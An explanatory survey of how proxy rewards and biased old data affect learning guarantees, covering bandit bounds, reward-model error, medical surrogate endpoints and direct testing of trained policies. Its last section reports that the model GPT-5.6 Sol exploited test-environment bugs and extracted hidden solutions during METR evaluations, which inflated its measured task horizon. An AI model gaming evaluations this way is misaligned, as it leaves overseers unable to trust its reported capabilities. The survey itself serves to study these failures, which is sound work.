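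The standard method, UCB, ignores the records. Its regret over T rounds is at most of order log T/Δ for each inferior option, where Δ is that option's gap to the best one. If the designer knows that the records come from the same distribution as the new rewards, existing methods reduce this bound to max(log T/Δ − N·Δ, 0), where N is the number of records for the option. Cheung and Lyu prove that, without further information about the bias, no policy can improve on UCB's bound when the records match the new market and also keep UCB's bound when they do not.

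The proof compares two markets. Suppose the company chooses between two versions of its product a million times, rewards are normal with unit variance, and version 1 earns 0.1 more than version 2 in the American records. In the first market, Singaporean customers behave the same way as American ones. In the second, version 1 earns the same as in the first, but version 2 earns 0.1 more than version 1. The American records are identical in both cases, so even with infinitely many of them, the company can only find out which market it is in by trying version 2 in Singapore.

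Suppose a policy trusts the records and tries version 2 only 50 times on average in the first market. Its regret there is 5, compared with about 280 for the best methods without records. Version 2's average differs by 0.2 between the markets, so each try adds 0.2²/2 = 0.02 to the KL divergence between what the policy observes in the first market and what it would observe in the second. The total is 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits how well anyone can tell two distributions apart, states that for any event E

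P₁(E) + P₂(not E) ≥ ½·exp(−KL) = 0.18.

In the first market, the policy has at most a 50/500,000, or 0.0001, probability of choosing version 2 in more than half of the rounds. In the second market, it therefore has about an 18% chance of choosing the inferior version at least half a million times. Its expected regret there is above 9,000.

In the general version, the gap between the options is T^(−β) for some β between 0 and ½. If a policy improves on UCB's regret by a factor of T^ε in the first market, its regret in the second is at least of order T^(1−β), which grows faster than √T. Another theorem by Cheung and Lyu covers smaller improvements. Suppose a policy's regret grows more slowly than every power of T, however large the bias. Then, with normal rewards of unit variance, each inferior option contributes at least 2·log T/Δ to the leading term of the regret. The best possible leading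 term without records is the same.

### Using a bias bound to choose

To get around the impossibility result, Cheung and Lyu give the policy a bias bound V for each option. Their method, MIN-UCB, computes two upper confidence bounds. For an option with n true rewards so far, which average R̄, and N old records, which average R̄_old, these are

R̄ + √(ℓ/n)

and

(n·R̄ + N·R̄_old)/(n + N) + √(ℓ/(n + N)) + V·N/(n + N),

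where ℓ grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The first is the usual UCB formula. The second pools all the data, which shrinks the margin for chance, and adds the most by which the records could have pulled the average down. If V is valid, both lie above the true average with high probability, so the smaller one does too. MIN-UCB takes the smaller bound for each option and chooses the option for which it is highest. With V infinite, it is the same as UCB.

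The regret guarantee depends on ω, which is V plus the option's bias (proxy average minus true average) and lies between 0 and 2V. Up to constant factors, each inferior option contributes at most

max{log T/Δ − N·Δ·max(1 − ω/Δ, 0)², Δ}.

The records for an option therefore reduce the bound when ω is below Δ, which is certain if V is below Δ/2. If ω is not below Δ, the guarantee is the same as UCB's. Cheung and Lyu prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no other use of the same V could reduce the bound much further.

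The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. Suppose that in the three-answer example, the designer's old records give A, B and C proxy scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, while their true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The biases are −0.28, −0.12 and +0.24, so the smallest V that is valid for all three is 0.28. For B, ω is 0.16 and the gap is 0.3, so each record replaces about 0.22 tries in the formula. For C, ω is 0.52, which exceeds the gap of 0.5, so its records replace no tries. Records that underrate an inferior option help the policy stop trying it sooner. Records of the best option do not appear in the formula, because the policy tries that option very often anyway.

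Another guarantee does not depend on the gaps. Ignoring logarithms, the standard worst case for K options is of order √(K·T), and this guarantee improves on it only when V is small compared with √(K/T). With two options and a million rounds, √(K/T) is about 0.0014. The policy can learn from its own rewards to about that precision over that many rounds, so less accurate records do not help in the worst case.

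In simulations with four options, MIN-UCB did well when V was small and about as well as UCB when V was large. More records increased its advantage at V = 0.1 and made little difference at V = 0.3. Two other methods that always used the records were less stable. The experiments used artificial, normally distributed rewards. They also used only valid bounds, so they do not test what happens when the designer gets V wrong.

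Setting V too small does not always cause harm. In the three-answer example, even V = 0 does no lasting damage, because with very many records A's upper bound is about 0.62 and B's is about 0.48, and the true rewards from trying C soon push C's bound below A's. But if the records had scored A at 0.45, the policy would settle on B and lose 0.3 in almost every round. It would hardly ever try A, so it would not collect the rewards that could correct A's score.

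### Naming the best option

Some designers only want to identify the best option, with an error probability of at most δ, using as few true rewards as possible. LUCB is a standard method for this. In each round it tries the current leader and its strongest rival, and it stops when the leader's lower confidence bound exceeds the rival's upper one. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) extends LUCB to use old records. The extended method, LUCB-H, computes each confidence bound twice, once without the records and once with them, allowing for a bias of up to V. It then keeps the smaller upper bound and the larger lower bound.

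LUCB-H can match LUCB when the records are misleading because it uses the overlap of two intervals, one that uses the records and one that doesn't. As long as V is valid, both intervals contain the true average with high probability, and their overlap is never wider than the interval without records. If the records are far off, a valid V must be large, which makes the interval based on them wide, so LUCB-H relies on the true rewards alone.

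Yang, Tan and Cheung also present an impossibility result for methods without V, but its proof contains an error. It requires the ratio of two quantities to grow without limit as δ shrinks, when in fact the ratio tends to 1. A lemma in the same paper leads to a simpler and stronger result. Take two situations with different best options. A method that errs with probability at most δ in both must collect enough data for the expected KL divergence between the situations to reach

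(1 − 2δ)·log((1 − δ)/δ).

Both true rewards and old records normally contribute to this total. But if the bias has no limit, the two situations can have identical records, which then contribute nothing, so the method needs as many true rewards as the classical lower bound requires without records. For example, suppose two options have unit variance and a gap of 0.1, with δ = 0.05, and in the alternative situation both averages have moved just past their midpoint. Each true reward contributes 0.05²/2 = 0.00125, and the required total is 2.65, so the method needs at least 2,120 true rewards on average, whatever the records contain.

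If V is valid, Yang, Tan and Cheung's guarantee for LUCB-H subtracts up to N·max(1 − 4ω/Δ, 0) tries for each inferior option, so records help only when ω is below a quarter of the gap Δ. The formula omits the true rewards that the best option may still need if its records are poor, so it is too optimistic when the inferior options have many good records.

In simulations with five options, LUCB-H needed about as many true rewards as LUCB when the records underrated the best option and overrated the others. It needed far fewer when the records erred in the opposite direction, but in that test they underrated every inferior option by exactly V, which makes ω zero, its best possible value. LUCB-H remained competitive when the bound V was slightly too small for the inferior options only, but it could do worse than LUCB when V was too small for the best option.

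### What transfer-learning theory adds

Research on classifiers had already run into the same unknown. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier trained on plentiful labels from a source domain, such as one group's email, and used in a target domain with few labels or none. Apart from sampling error, every classification rule in the class under consideration satisfies

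target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ.

The divergence d measures how differently the two domains distribute their cases. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, between how often the two rules disagree in one domain and how often they disagree in the other. A designer can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. The other term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single rule achieves, and estimating it requires labels from both domains.

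When proxy raters and experts judge the same kind of cases, d is zero and the difficulty comes entirely from λ. For the student doctors who misjudged 5% of patients, λ is 0.05, so copying them perfectly lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points. For the students who swapped the two headache treatments, every rule that agrees with them disagrees with the expert, so λ is 1 and the inequality gives no information. Here λ has the same role as the bias bound V.

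Ben-David and colleagues also train on both kinds of labels, weighting the target error by α and the source error by 1 − α. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)·(d/2 + λ). With the best α, their bound is at least as tight as the one for target labels alone. But a tighter upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, and the designer has to supply a value for λ. On a sentiment-classification problem, intermediate values of α did better than training on either dataset alone or weighting every example equally.

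Adding data from a source too unlike the target can make a classifier worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, show that having many sources need not solve this, even when the same classifier is best for every source and for the target. Someone who knew how each source related to the target could reduce error by adding more sources of a fixed size. Without that knowledge, no procedure can guarantee an error rate that improves with the number of sources, unless the labels have little noise, in which case pooling all the data is nearly optimal.

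Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that ranking the sources by their distance from the target is enough to combine them nearly optimally. A ranking is easier for the designer to provide than a numerical V. For example, if users' tastes drift slowly, recent logs are probably closer to the present than old ones, even if nobody can quantify the difference.

They point out that with a single source, a procedure that adapts to the unknown relation always exists. This is compatible with Cheung and Lyu's result because the guarantee concerns rates, which ignore constant factors, and the target labels have already been collected. The test in the table at the start of this section similarly gives a gain when the proxy is unbiased and a limited loss otherwise. In a bandit problem, however, the gain comes from collecting fewer true rewards, which are the data that would reveal the bias.

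### Why paired labels avoid the problem

These results are consistent with the success of correction with paired labels. With unpaired data, the designer can estimate the bias only by subtracting the expert average from the proxy's average. Subtracting this estimate from the proxy's average just gives back the expert average.

With paired labels, much of the variation between answers cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If both scores have unit variance and a correlation of 0.95, the bias estimated from 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.03 instead of 0.1, whatever the size of the bias. Cheung and Lyu's result does not apply to the surrogate-reward bandits of Ji and colleagues because there too a proxy reward accompanies every true reward.

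Knowing where the proxy raters are biased does not replace this measurement. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) claims that if raters are biased on a small share of questions and someone flags those questions, a majority vote among the raters is enough to find the better answers. The argument fails because the two worlds it compares produce the same votes. For example, suppose that in one world the first answer is better and raters prefer the better answer 60% of the time, while in the other the second answer is better and raters prefer the better answer 40% of the time. The first answer wins 60% of the votes in both worlds, so no number of votes can show which answer is better, but a few expert labels on the flagged questions could.

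## Which of these conditions can be checked in practice?

Every guarantee so far depends on conditions that the designer must check or assume. Data can confirm a few of them. For several others, one counterexample would refute the condition, but no amount of data can confirm it. A condition may also hold for the behaviour that the designer examined but fail for the behaviour that training produces.

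| Condition | What would test it | What the test can show | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label a random sample | A record of the draw | Confirms it | Needs a new sample from the new policy |
| An added reward is potential-based | Its formula | Confirms it | Still holds |
| The proxy is a rescaled true reward | True rewards of several answers | Refutes it only | Unchanged |
| Correlation r is at least some value | Paired labels on the base policy's answers | Supports it within a margin of error | Needs new labels if the new policy becomes the base |
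| χ² is below some value | Behaviour of both policies | Gives an estimate that is easily too low | Needs a new estimate after each update |
| The proxy has light tails | Proxy scores | Neither confirms nor refutes it | Optimisation seeks out extremes that the sample missed |
| Shared level sets | Expert labels on questions the proxy policy treats alike | Refutes it only | Unchanged for the same questions |
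| Image inclusion | The true policy's answers | Gives evidence against it | Unchanged for the same questions |
| Encoding with D dimensions | Fit to held-out proxy labels | Gives evidence against a small D | Unchanged for the same questions |
| Lipschitz constant is at most L | Both policies' answers to pairs of questions | Refutes it only | Unchanged for the same questions |
| Bias is at most V | Expert and proxy averages | Refutes a small V, supports only a large one | Needs a new V if people or options change |

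### What the designer can secure in advance

Prediction-powered inference relies on experts labeling a random sample of the answers. The designer can ensure this by choosing the sample with a random-number generator, so this condition needs no statistical test.

If labels are missing, the labeled answers may no longer be a random sample, but the designer can count the gaps. When scores lie between 0 and 1, filling every gap with 0 gives a lower limit on the average of the full set of labels, and filling them with 1 gives an upper limit. If the experts in the three-answer example skip every C, about 2% of the labels are missing, and the limits are 0.735 and 0.755, compared with a true average of 0.743.

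Potential-based shaping is easy to verify because the designer only has to read the formula for the added reward. The proof covers every policy, so the guarantee still holds as training changes the policy. It is harder to check whether the proxy is a rescaled copy of the true reward. Three answers can disprove this if the gaps between their scores have different ratios under the two rewards, but agreement on a thousand answers does not guarantee agreement on the next one.

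### Estimating correlation and distance

Suppose 100 paired labels from the base policy give a correlation r of 0.5. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. Underestimating r is safe in the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, so the designer should use the lower end. The bound then guarantees an improvement only if the ratio of the proxy gain to √χ² exceeds 0.94, rather than the 0.87 required at r = 0.5. Weak correlations take more labels to establish. With a sample correlation of 0.1, the interval excludes zero only with about 385 pairs. Random errors in the experts' labels make the estimate of r too low, which is also safe.

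The normal formula can be badly wrong when the proxy errs mainly on rare answers. In the three-answer example, a sample of 100 answers that misses C gives a correlation of 1, which would suggest that no penalty is needed.

In all five of their environments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under the base policy, but that this correlation broke down when they optimised the proxy without a penalty. Their bound still holds, because it uses r only for the base policy and accounts for the change in behaviour through χ². But a designer who uses the new policy as the base for another round needs new expert labels, because r may have fallen, as it does in the three-answer example.

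Liu and colleagues report that there is no principled way to choose r when the designer can only estimate it roughly, and the choice can greatly affect the true reward. In the tomato grid world, the base policy earned a true reward of 5.96. Policies trained with an assumed r between 0.2 and 0.6 earned between 6.65 and 8.24, while those trained with 0.1, or with 0.7 and above, earned about 1 or less. A low r should make the method more cautious, so the low reward at 0.1 probably came from the training or from a poor estimate of χ².

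Both groups estimate χ² with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues compared its output with the exact log ratio in the glucose simulator and found a good match. The estimate may fail for behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows, where the network has few examples and the true ratio is largest. Liu and colleagues' discriminator detected no behaviour new to the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators, whichever policy they tested. They suspect that the network was not fully trained or could not recognise rare events.

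The steps that keep training stable can hide the same behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty on any single action because removing the cap caused numerical errors that stopped training. They also drop the highest and lowest 1% of ratios before averaging. One policy from the earlier discussion of heavy tails gave extreme answers 0.1% of the time and had a χ² of 1,000,000. Those answers are all in the top 1% of ratios, so the trimmed average would put the policy's χ² near zero.

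Liu and colleagues prove that the discriminator's average error in the ratio shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. The result bounds only the average error under the base policy, which can be small while the error in χ² is large. Suppose the base policy takes some action once in a million steps and the new policy takes it a thousand times as often. A discriminator that misses this change has an average error of only 0.001 but underestimates χ² by about 1, which is roughly the whole χ² divergence of "always A".

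A chatbot's developer can calculate the probability of a given answer under both policies, so they don't need a discriminator to estimate the ratio between them. But they still have to estimate χ² from a sample of answers, and the estimate will be too low if the sample misses the few answers with very large ratios.

### Why tails cannot be confirmed

No finite set of proxy scores shows whether the proxy is light-tailed. A mixture that draws from a heavy-tailed distribution with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise from a light-tailed one, is heavy-tailed, but 10,000 scores drawn from it have a 99% chance of containing nothing from the heavy-tailed part. Conversely, a heavy-tailed distribution that is cut off at a high enough value becomes light-tailed but produces almost the same samples.

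Bahadur and Savage used this kind of argument in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956). They proved that if a statistician knows only that a distribution's average is finite, no method can give confidence intervals for it that are both valid and of limited length. This is because a very rare, very large value can always move the average without appearing in the sample.

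Rare high scores are a bigger problem under optimisation than in ordinary sampling, because optimisation searches for them. The designer's best response is to cap the proxy reward. The designer then doesn't need to check the proxy's upper tail, but the cap changes the proxy, so the designer must measure r for the capped version.

### Testing the structural conditions

The two-stage method of Zhu and colleagues requires the proxy and true policies to group questions in the same way. A single pair of questions can refute this condition if the proxy policy treats them alike and the true policy does not. To look for such pairs, the designer can compute which questions the fitted proxy policy treats almost identically and ask experts about them. In the example where the students merged ordinary and morning headaches, about 500 expert comparisons would be enough to detect the mistake at the assumed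 noise level.

Failing to find such a pair does not confirm the condition. Suppose the designer draws 300 random pairs of patients whom the students treat alike, and the experts would treat every pair alike too. The designer can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs the students treat alike break the condition, but those could easily include patients with a dangerous kind of headache.

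Image inclusion is harder to test because it concerns all the answer distributions of the true policy, which the designer is trying to learn. If experts repeatedly choose a treatment that the students give to nobody, that is evidence against the condition. But showing that students use every treatment would not confirm it, since the condition also requires them to use the same probabilities as the experts.

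A sample of questions gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L, while the theorem requires an upper bound. For each pair of questions, L must be at least the distance between the true policy's answers divided by the distance between the proxy policy's answers. In the example with swapped headache treatments, the largest such ratio in the sample is 1, but one more pair on which the students' answers differ by 0.01 and the experts' by 0.3 would raise it to 30. The formula for the number of expert labels raises a constant that includes L to the power D, so underestimating L can make the label count far too low.

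The developer can at least experiment with the number of dimensions, D, by fitting the proxy policy with several values and seeing when its predictions of new student choices stop improving. This shows which values are too small for the questions in the data.

Training the adapter changes neither the proxy policy nor the true policy, so evidence about these conditions remains valid after training unless users start asking different kinds of questions.

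### Where a bias bound comes from

Expert labels can show that a bias bound V is too small, but the smallest V they can support is too large to be of much use. Suppose 100 expert labels with a variance of 1 have the same average as a huge proxy dataset. The 95% interval for the bias then runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, which suggests setting V to 0.2. By the earlier formula, the proxy data would then be worth 25 extra expert labels. But V came from the same 100 labels, so the designer would be counting them twice.

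A useful V must therefore come from outside the data at hand. A company that has launched ten products in both Singapore and the United States could use the largest bias among those ten. If the next product is like a random draw from the same kind of product, its bias has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding V. This is a modest guarantee, and judging whether the new product is comparable to the old ones takes knowledge of the markets.

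### Low test error and high regret

Developers often judge a reward model by its error on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies when a low test error ensures low regret. This depends on how well the test data cover rare behaviour.

Suppose a reward model scores A and B correctly in the three-answer example but gives C a score of 1.0 instead of 0.4. Its average error over the base policy's answers is only 0.02·0.6 = 0.012. Yet the policy that maximises its scores always answers C, so its regret is 0.5, the largest possible.

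A low enough test error would have prevented this. Let y* be the best answer, ŷ the answer that the reward model scores highest, and e(y) the size of its error on answer y. Since the model scores ŷ at least as high as y*, the regret cannot exceed e(y*) + e(ŷ). If p_min is the base policy's probability of its rarest answer, these two errors contribute at least p_min·[e(y*) + e(ŷ)] to the average. Therefore

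regret ≤ average error / p_min.

Here p_min is 0.02, so an average error below 0.01 keeps the regret below 0.5 and rules out C. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret. They also prove that, for any fixed test error, a reward model with that error can lead to high regret under some realistic data distributions. For a chatbot, p_min is so small that no achievable test error would give a useful limit on regret.

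They show that similar problems remain when developers add a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Suppose the base policy gives C a probability of 0.0002 and splits the rest equally between A and B, and β is 0.1. If the reward model is right about A and B but scores C at 2.15, the KL-regularised optimum answers C 99% of the time, even though the reward model's average error under the base policy is only 0.00035.

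Test error is more informative when the developer also knows how far the new policy has moved. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε. Their proof in fact gives the slightly better limit √(1 − ε). With this value of r, their bound on the true gain is positive when

G̃ > √(ε·χ²),

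where G̃ is again the proxy gain in standard deviations. With ε = 0.01, the proxy gain must exceed 0.10 for a policy as far from the base as "always A", and 0.70 for one as far away as "always C". The same test error therefore supports a moderate change much better than an extreme one.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case with four actions in which maximising the fitted reward gives an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number n of comparisons. In the same case, subtracting a margin for uncertainty before maximising gives a regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This pessimistic method needs data that cover good behaviour well. It also needs a limit on the size of the fitted rewards, which neural networks may not satisfy, as *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) points out. A developer can impose such a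 limit, but cannot fully check whether the data cover the best policy before knowing what that policy does.

Benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that this figure can be misleading because benchmark answers may differ substantially from those of the policy in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models by the policies they produced and found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. Models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The method used to measure accuracy also strongly affected how well it predicted policy performance.

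### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have been checking proxies for decades. Their proxies, called surrogate endpoints, are measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes that take longer to observe, such as strokes or deaths.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The investigators first gave patients a drug and randomised only those whose irregular beats it suppressed, so everyone in the comparison had already improved on the surrogate. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the deaths over an average of ten months.

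| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% with the placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early because of the excess deaths.

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict standard. A surrogate must predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it, so that patients with the same surrogate value have the same distribution of outcomes whether or not they were treated. For a reward model, this means answers with the same proxy reward must have the same distribution of true rewards under the new policy as under the base policy.

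This criterion is hard to verify. A researcher needs a trial that measures the outcome itself, and the surrogate was supposed to make such a trial unnecessary. Even then, failing to find a remaining effect does not prove there is none, and a result for one drug may not apply to another.

Meeting the criterion also doesn't prevent harm. In the three-answer example, each answer has a different proxy reward, so the proxy reward determines the true reward under every policy. The criterion holds exactly, yet "always C" does worse than the base policy. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcomes worse.

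VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, identifies the possible causes. A treatment may do harm in a way that bypasses the surrogate, as the CAST drugs probably did by provoking fatal arrhythmias. Something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, as easy questions can raise both the proxy and the true reward. Or the treatment may raise the surrogate in cases where a higher value does not improve the outcome, as in the three-answer example.

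Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for Surrogate End Points*, gave conditions that exclude the paradox, and VanderWeele extended them. One set of sufficient conditions requires that

- the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate;
- among patients who are alike in the other causes of the outcome, a higher surrogate value never goes with a worse average outcome;
- among such patients, the treatment never lowers the chance that the surrogate exceeds any given level.

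The average outcome then cannot fall, because it is the average of a function that never decreases over a distribution that has only moved upwards.

"Always C" violates only the requirement that a higher surrogate value never goes with a worse outcome. The version of C with less padding meets this requirement because its proxy puts the three answers in the right order. But a mixture of A and C still has a lower average proxy score than "always B", although the mixture is better. Moving from the mixture to B does not meet the conditions, because 43% of the mixture's answers score above 0.5 on the proxy and B never does. A designer can see this without expert labels by comparing whole distributions of proxy scores instead of averages.

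Checking the other two conditions requires paired labels. Experts can compare answers from the old and new policies that have equal proxy rewards, and can check whether answers with higher proxy rewards are better than other answers to the same question. Either check can reveal a bad proxy, but passing both doesn't show that the conditions hold for answers outside the sample.

In *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) proposed measuring how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across many clinical trials. A developer could similarly record the gain in proxy reward and the gain in expert scores for each past training run. Comparing these gains is a more direct test of whether optimising the proxy improves expert scores than a correlation between individual answers.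 But the record may not apply to a much stronger optimiser, just as results from past trials may not apply to a new class of drug.

### Testing the trained policy instead

A designer can avoid most of these conditions by having experts score a random sample of the trained policy's own answers. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n scores exceeds the policy's true average by m or more:

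P(sample average − true average ≥ m) ≤ exp(−2nm²).

Suppose the designer knows the base policy's average and observes that the new policy scores 0.02 higher, or two points out of a hundred. To be 95% confident that the gain is real, the designer needs enough expert labels, n, to make exp(−2n·0.02²) at most 0.05, which is about 3,700. If the base policy's average is also uncertain, the comparison takes about 7,500 labels for each policy. Larger gains require far fewer labels. In the three-answer example, the policy at t = 10 gains 0.081, which takes only about 230 labels to confirm with the same confidence when the base average is known.

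Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst distribution of scores between 0 and 1. A normal approximation would cut the 3,700 labels to at most about 1,700, and paired scores from an automatic judge can reduce the number further. If scores had no lower limit, the result of Bahadur and Savage would imply that no number of labels could certify an average gain without further assumptions.

Repeated testing requires more labels. If the developer scores 20 versions of the policy and keeps the best, one of them may look good by chance. Allowing for this doubles the number of labels needed for each version, to about 7,500. Training on the test scores is worse, because the scores become another proxy and the calculation no longer applies. The developer needs fresh labels for the final test.

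An acceptable average can also hide rare failures. If each answer fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,700 answers without a failure, the designer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 answer in 1,200 fails. For a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, that could still mean up to about 800 failures a day. Experts can review answers that an automatic judge flags, but the 3/n limit still applies to failures it doesn't flag.

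Testing a policy directly means letting it act, which can do harm. CAST, a direct test, revealed the danger through patients' deaths. Testing an AI agent in a simulator or an isolated environment reduces the risk, but the designer must then assume that the agent behaves the same way elsewhere.

### When the test is another proxy

In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In a post subject to OpenAI's review and approval, METR (2026) reported that the measurement depended heavily on how the group detected and treated cheating. The detected rate of cheating was higher than for any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software.

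GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A program that checks only whether the final result passes would count these attempts as successes. The model's estimated long-task score is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and The Decoder reports that METR considers none of the figures a reliable measurement.

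The lower figure could still be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success. It could also be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had not cheated. More runs would reduce the random error under either scoring rule, but would not show which rule measures what the designer wants to know.
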